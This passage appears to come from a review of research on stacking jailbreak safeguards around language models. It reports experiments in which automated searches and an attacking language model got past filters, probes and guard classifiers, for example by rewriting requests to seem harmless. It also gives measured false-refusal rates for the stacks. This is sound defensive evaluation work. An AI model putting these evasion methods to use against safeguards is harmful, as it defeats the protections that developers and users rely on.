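Keeping a filter private also harms people other than attackers. Smaller companies can't use it, and independent researchers can't easily look for its weaknesses or for groups of users it wrongly refuses. Cryptographers generally avoid relying on a secret design. Maurer and Massey make what they call the usual assumption, that the enemy knows the cipher exactly and lacks only the key. A user can replace a leaked key in a moment, but a developer whose filter leaks has to train a new one, which may well have many of the same weaknesses.

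### Limiting repeated attempts

Limits on attempts have been in use the longest. Mike Dahlin, in lecture notes for a University of Texas course on computer systems, recommends a pause after each wrong password and a lockout or very long delay after several. In the router case, the manufacturer Technicolor told the CERT Coordination Center that its routers locked for five minutes after five retries, and that trying every PIN would take about 189 hours. That is just under eight days, which might not deter a patient attacker nearby. If the replies had not revealed when the first half of the PIN was right, an attacker would have had about 900 times as many PINs to try, and the same lockout would have stretched the search to nearly 20 years.

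Technicolor planned a stricter rule. The router would lock after ten wrong PINs and stay locked until its owner reset it. That would stop an unattended search, but anyone within range could lock the feature on purpose.

For language models, a lockout would also affect people whose work resembles misuse. Suppose a service suspends anyone with three refusals in 100 conversations. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1% and the errors are independent, about 1 harmless user in 6,700 would be suspended. A biologist whose ordinary questions set off the filter 5% of the time would have an 88% chance of being suspended. The service could review such cases by hand, but this costs money and requires employees to read private conversations.

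Limiting the number of attempts per account also protects a filter less than it protects a password. Dahlin recommends adding a different number, called a salt, to each user's password before encrypting it, so that an attacker has to crack the accounts one at a time. A language-model service usually runs the same filters for everyone, so attempts from many accounts count toward the same search. If a search takes 3,000 attempts and each account allows 100, the attacker needs 30 accounts. An attack prepared on a stand-in for the service needs few attempts on the real one, and McKenzie and colleagues expect monitoring to be less likely to catch it.

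## Measurements on layered safeguards around language models

Researchers often recommend stacking safeguards around a language model. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says developers do this because every technique has limits. But according to Alotaibi and Ahmed, nobody had measured whether any two safeguards for language models fail on different inputs. They attacked the seven safeguards in their stack one at a time, in pairs and all together.

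### Three questions about joint failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed ask three questions about their stack:

- If the attacker can write a new prompt for each safeguard, do the same harmful requests get past all of them?
- If every safeguard receives the same prompt, do they miss it together?
- If the attacker targets the assembled stack, how often does the attack succeed?

The earlier formula for the joint miss rate of two layers concerns the second question.

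### Seven safeguards around an older model

The main target was Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak built-in protections. The researchers chose a weak model because they could only measure whether safeguards fail together if the safeguards sometimes failed. The attacker tried to get the model to comply with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that also includes 100 matching harmless prompts.

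The attack was a program that searched for a framing of each request that the model would answer. The program was given the identity of the safeguard and typically tried about 720 prompts per request. The researchers ran it three times, for a total of 300 attempts against each safeguard, and used another language model to judge whether the replies were harmful. They set the adjustable safeguards to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions.

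The table shows how each safeguard did on its own. The last column includes prompts that the model itself refused.

| Safeguard | What it does | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Likelihood filter | blocks text that the model finds improbable | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Anomaly test | blocks text with unusual surface features | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Early probe | reads the model's internal numbers at an early layer | 0.75 | 0.15 |
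| Middle probe | reads them at a middle layer | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| Refusal prompt | adds instructions that encourage refusal | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Perturbation vote | alters characters in several copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the replies | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Guard classifier | a language model trained to recognise unsafe prompts and replies | 0.03 | 0.26 |

Only the guard classifier and the perturbation vote made a measurable difference. The results for the other five safeguards were within the margin of error of the result with no safeguard.

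Some of those five safeguards do work against some simpler, static attacks. The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 requests in their plain form, but none of the prompts that the search produced. The likelihood filter stopped every prompt that contained one ready-made string of characters that succeeded on 32% of requests without the filter. But it stopped none of the search's prompts, because they consisted of ordinary sentences.

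The language model that judged the replies made mistakes, so one of the researchers relabelled 618 replies, most of them difficult for the model to classify, and counted more of them as harmful than the model had. Using the researcher's labels raised the success rates by at most 0.06, far too little to close the gap between the guard and the rest.

### Requests that get past two safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared which requests got past each safeguard when the attack targeted the safeguards separately. The results would agree somewhat even without safeguards, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. The researchers measured this baseline agreement using the three runs against the undefended model, where the correlation between pairs of runs averaged 0.62.

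For the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest was 0.026 above the average correlation between two runs against the undefended model, and the three estimates behind that average ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. No pair of safeguards therefore agreed distinguishably more than two runs against the undefended model did. When the researchers adjusted for how often each request had succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures has the same structure, in which some inputs are harder than others for every program.

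This result shows little about whether effective safeguards share weaknesses. Five of the six safeguards in these pairs barely affected the attack. Attacking two of them separately is almost the same as attacking the undefended model twice, so one would expect a correlation near 0.62. The guard did affect the attack, but it let so few requests through that its correlations with the others, between 0.01 and 0.11, don't mean much. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method works only for safeguards that fail reasonably often.

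### The same prompt sent to every safeguard

The researchers then collected the final prompts from one run of all eight searches, seven against the safeguards and one against the undefended model. They sent each of these 800 prompts to every safeguard. The guard blocked 786, the middle probe 30 and the anomaly test 7. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none.

The refusal prompt and the perturbation vote, which don't block prompts, changed nearly every reply. The attack succeeded on 73.5% of the prompts without any safeguard, 71% with the refusal prompt, and 57% with the perturbation vote.

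On these prompts, neither the likelihood filter nor the early probe did anything, so each safeguard's results have a correlation of 1 with those of the undefended model. For the same reason, the correlation between the two safeguards' failures is exactly 1, which could be mistaken for a complete overlap between their blind spots. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the undefended model in any such test.

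### Rules and language-model judges

Testing whether working safeguards miss the same harmful inputs requires safeguards that catch most, but not all, of those inputs. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested several such safeguards that check the actions of AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, change files and use other software. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of a proposed action, and the others were language models acting as judges. The tests included 560 actions that a safeguard should block.

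| Pair | Misses of each | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge missed the same actions about as often as independent safeguards would. The two judges did so almost five times as often, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. The difficulty of the actions accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' agreement, depending on how Yang measured it. He could not separate this effect from the most obvious explanation, which is that language models resemble one another more than they resemble a list of patterns.

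These figures count an action as caught if a safeguard sends it to a human for review, as one judge did for 47 of the 560 actions. If nobody is available to review them, those actions count as misses. Yang reports that five of his conclusions reversed depending on which way he counted.

The results probably overstate how well the rules work, because their developers had added new rules after finding actions in the test material that the old ones missed. The rules were written for two of Yang's three main test sets. On the third, they missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked. On a separate collection, where every safeguard missed most of the harmful actions, the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' misses was about midway between the level expected if they were independent and complete overlap. Yang also didn't test the safeguards against an attacker who adapts to them,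 and he warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

He also found that a better safeguard doesn't necessarily improve the stack. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rules' miss rate by 20%, but any three judges together already caught every action the extra rules caught. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the harmful actions on its own, yet it caught a few that groups of three judges had missed.

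### The assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran their search against complete stacks, in which any safeguard could stop the attack. They compared the results with a prediction from the separate tests, which was the share of requests for which the attack had individually got past every safeguard in the stack.

| Stack | Attacks that succeeded | Predicted | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
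| All seven | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Six, without the guard | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly test | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Middle probe and early probe | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Anomaly test and perturbation vote | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Adding six safeguards to the guard made no measurable difference to this attack. Without the guard, the six together let through somewhat less than the best one did alone, although the margins of error overlap. No pair did better than its stronger member.

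In every stack without the guard, the attack succeeded more often than predicted from the separate tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards and conclude that separate tests give a best-case estimate.

### How much of the gap is luck

The prediction would be too low even if the safeguards did not interact, because a search can succeed on a request in one run and fail on the same request in another. The prediction counts a request only if several searches all succeeded, whereas an attack on the whole stack has to succeed only once.

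Suppose that two safeguards do nothing. A single search against the pair then succeeds on 0.74 of requests, as it does against the undefended model. The formula for joint misses holds for any two events, so it also gives the share of requests on which two separate searches both succeed:

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67.

The separate tests would therefore predict 0.67 for a pair that actually lets through 0.74, a gap of 0.07. The four real pairs had gaps between 0.07 and 0.09.

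The likelihood filter and the anomaly test are close to this imaginary pair. Neither changes the prompt or the reply, and between them they blocked 7 of the 800 shared prompts, so they had almost no way to interact. Their gap was still 0.07.

Luck lowers the prediction further when there are more safeguards. Six searches against no defence would all succeed on about half of the requests (48% to 56%, under two simple models of how requests differ). Attacks on six safeguards that did nothing would therefore have a predicted success rate of about 0.5 and an actual rate of 0.74. Luck alone could produce a gap of about 0.2, twice the gap of 0.10 the researchers found for their six safeguards.

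They saw the same pattern with a second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses harmful requests more readily than Vicuna. The six safeguards without the guard let through 0.063 of requests, while the prediction was 0.013. The attack succeeded on 0.147 of requests against the undefended Llama model, and the correlation between runs was 0.304. Two runs would therefore both succeed on about 0.06 of requests, and six runs would all succeed on far fewer.

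Alotaibi and Ahmed don't address this explanation. They used repeated runs against the undefended model as a baseline for their correlations, but not for the gap between predicted and measured success. They tested the gap for statistical significance, which can rule out chance variation from having only 300 attempts. But luck in the search systematically lowers the prediction, so more attempts would not remove the gap.

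They could check this with their existing data by counting the requests that two undefended runs both reached and comparing that count with a third run. Until somebody does, the attack results don't show that testing safeguards separately overstates the security of the stack. Interactions between safeguards may still contribute to the gap, but nobody knows how much. A tester could also reduce the effect of luck by repeating the search against each safeguard and counting a request as reachable if any attempt succeeds.

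### Harmless prompts that only the stack refuses

The evidence for interactions is much better for false refusals. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Luck in the search can't explain this, because the researchers did not run a search on harmless prompts. The result was also the same in all three runs.

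Alotaibi and Ahmed's explanation is that two of the safeguards change what the model does. The refusal prompt makes the model more cautious, and the perturbation vote gives it altered text. Together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

Because the safeguards' false refusals overlapped, they would have affected 60 of the 100 prompts if the safeguards had not interacted. Independent false refusals at the same individual rates would have affected 81. The interactions raised the actual total above 81.

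The stack refused all but two of a second set of 400 harmless prompts, chosen because models tend to refuse them. The refusal rate predicted from the separate tests was 90%. Most of the refusals were due to the refusal prompt, which produced a refusal rate of 86% by itself.

The guard on its own refused 26% of the matched harmless prompts and let through 3% of attacks. Together, all seven safeguards refused 83% of the harmless prompts and let through 2% of attacks. Against this attack, the other six tripled the false refusals without a measurable gain in security. No ordinary service could accept that many false refusals, so the seven-layer stack is useful only as an experiment.

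The researchers set the threshold to block at most 1% of ordinary instructions, but the middle probe still blocked 26% of the matched harmless prompts. A threshold chosen on everyday traffic can be far too strict for people whose work involves sensitive subjects.

### A different attack

The guard's strong result depended on the attack. In a further test, the attacker was a language model that revised its prompts after reading the target's replies. It got past the guard on 19% of requests, compared with 3% for the original search, and typically tried 24 prompts per request, a thirtieth as many. The original search put ordinary sentences around the request, and the guard recognised this as an attempt to manipulate the target. The attacking model rewrote the request itself so that it seemed harmless.

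Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the guard still defeated 81% of these attempts. But 78% failed without any safeguard, so the guard may have contributed very little. The guard's test may also have been harder than the undefended model's, because searches against a safeguard started from prompts that had already worked on that model.

The refusal prompt did much better. It had been useless against the original search, but it cut the success of the language-model attack from 22% to 7%, more than any other safeguard. This is the study's best argument for layering, because each of these two safeguards worked well against a different attack, and an operator doesn't know which attack will come next. It is less certain that they would work well together, because the results for the language-model attack cover only single safeguards and an attacker could also combine the two attacks.

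### A different model

With all seven safeguards around Llama-2-7b-chat, none of the 300 attempts succeeded. The stack also refused every harmless prompt in both test sets. Even without safeguards, Llama refused half of the matched harmless prompts.

The attack on Llama succeeded on 50% of requests with the perturbation vote and 15% without it, but most of the difference came from the prompts that the two searches found. When the researchers took the prompts found by attacking the perturbation vote and tried them on the undefended model, the prompts succeeded on 42% of requests. The 15% was therefore well below what an attacker could achieve against the undefended model, and comparisons between separate searches can be misleading for reasons other than luck.

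### Combinations against existing attacks

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, looked for combinations of safeguards that an operator could use. They collected 19 attacks and 15 defences from earlier research and selected five attacks of different kinds that worked well on undefended models. They kept the defences that least harmed the model's answers to ordinary questions, then tested them alone and together.

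Like Alotaibi and Ahmed, they used Vicuna and the 100 requests from JailbreakBench. They also attacked GPT-3.5, an old commercial model. Depending on the type of attack, each request could be tried between 5 and 80 times, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. The table gives the average reduction in attack success. "Usefulness" is how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model, and the last column gives its relative change.

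| Defence | Fall in attack success | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, a small prompt filter | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| WildGuard, a larger prompt filter | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Prompt Guard and WildGuard | 86.7% | −9.6% |
| Two prompt filters and two reply filters | 94.6% | −7.8% |
| Two prompt filters, a reminder and three reply filters | 97.4% | −9.2% |

The reminder is a set of instructions telling the model to behave responsibly, much like the refusal prompt in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack. The combination in the last row delayed replies by about two seconds on average, while Prompt Guard and WildGuard added no measurable delay.

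Some safeguards were much more valuable in combination than their results alone suggested. The table shows how often an attack called SequentialBreak succeeded.

| Defence | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Reminder | 96% | 98% |
| Two prompt filters and three reply filters | 19% | 15% |
| The same filters and the reminder | 5% | 6% |

The reminder had almost no effect on its own, but adding it to the filters cut the number of attacks that still got through by more than half. Adding it to only the two prompt filters made little difference, so it may have changed the model's replies in ways that helped the reply filters recognise them.

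On its own, Prompt Guard also looked useless against another attack, ReNeLLM, which succeeded on 94% of requests to Vicuna with the filter and 91% without it. With WildGuard alone, the attack succeeded on 60%, and adding Prompt Guard lowered this to 43%. The attack could try each request up to 80 times, so a filter that blocked many of its prompts could still let one through. Once WildGuard had removed most of the working prompts, each further block probably had a greater effect on the success rate.

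In these two cases, testing the safeguard alone understated what it added to the stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe the opposite error. An operator who removed every layer that seemed ineffective by itself would have made both systems less secure.

But Luo and Han's attackers did not adapt to the defences. They acknowledge that by choosing attacks on undefended models they may have missed attacks that target specific safeguards. In their tests, a filter for improbable text cut the success of one attack on Vicuna from 93% to 1% but left another at 100%. An attacker who can choose between the two will use the second, so an average over five attacks overstates the protection.

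The combinations also worked on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where the three that Luo and Han recommend reduced attack success by 85% to 100% on average. These averages count each attack equally, although one attack succeeded on 74% of requests against the undefended GPT-5.4-mini and another on only 2%. Luo and Han left out the strongest commercial models, partly because the attacks almost never worked on them in early trials.

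On 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the two larger combinations refused 7% to 8%, and Prompt Guard with WildGuard refused about 1%. The prompts and models differ from those in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, so these rates aren't directly comparable with its 83%. But they show that even a stack of six safeguards doesn't have to refuse most harmless prompts.

### Safeguards in commercial use

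The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems that combine safety training with filters on prompts and replies as "increasingly studied and deployed". It finds that developers have made progress but that attackers still often succeed. Its evidence is developers' own figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. For major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell over time but stayed relatively high. These figures don't show how much each safeguard contributed, and the newest of those models is now more than a year old.

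The most detailed results from a developer are Cunningham and colleagues' figures for Anthropic's filters. They come from attacks on the complete system, so they don't depend on assumptions about how the layers' misses combine. But they apply only to that system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers use different safeguards and that best practices are not yet established, so one company's results are a poor guide to how well another company's layers work together.
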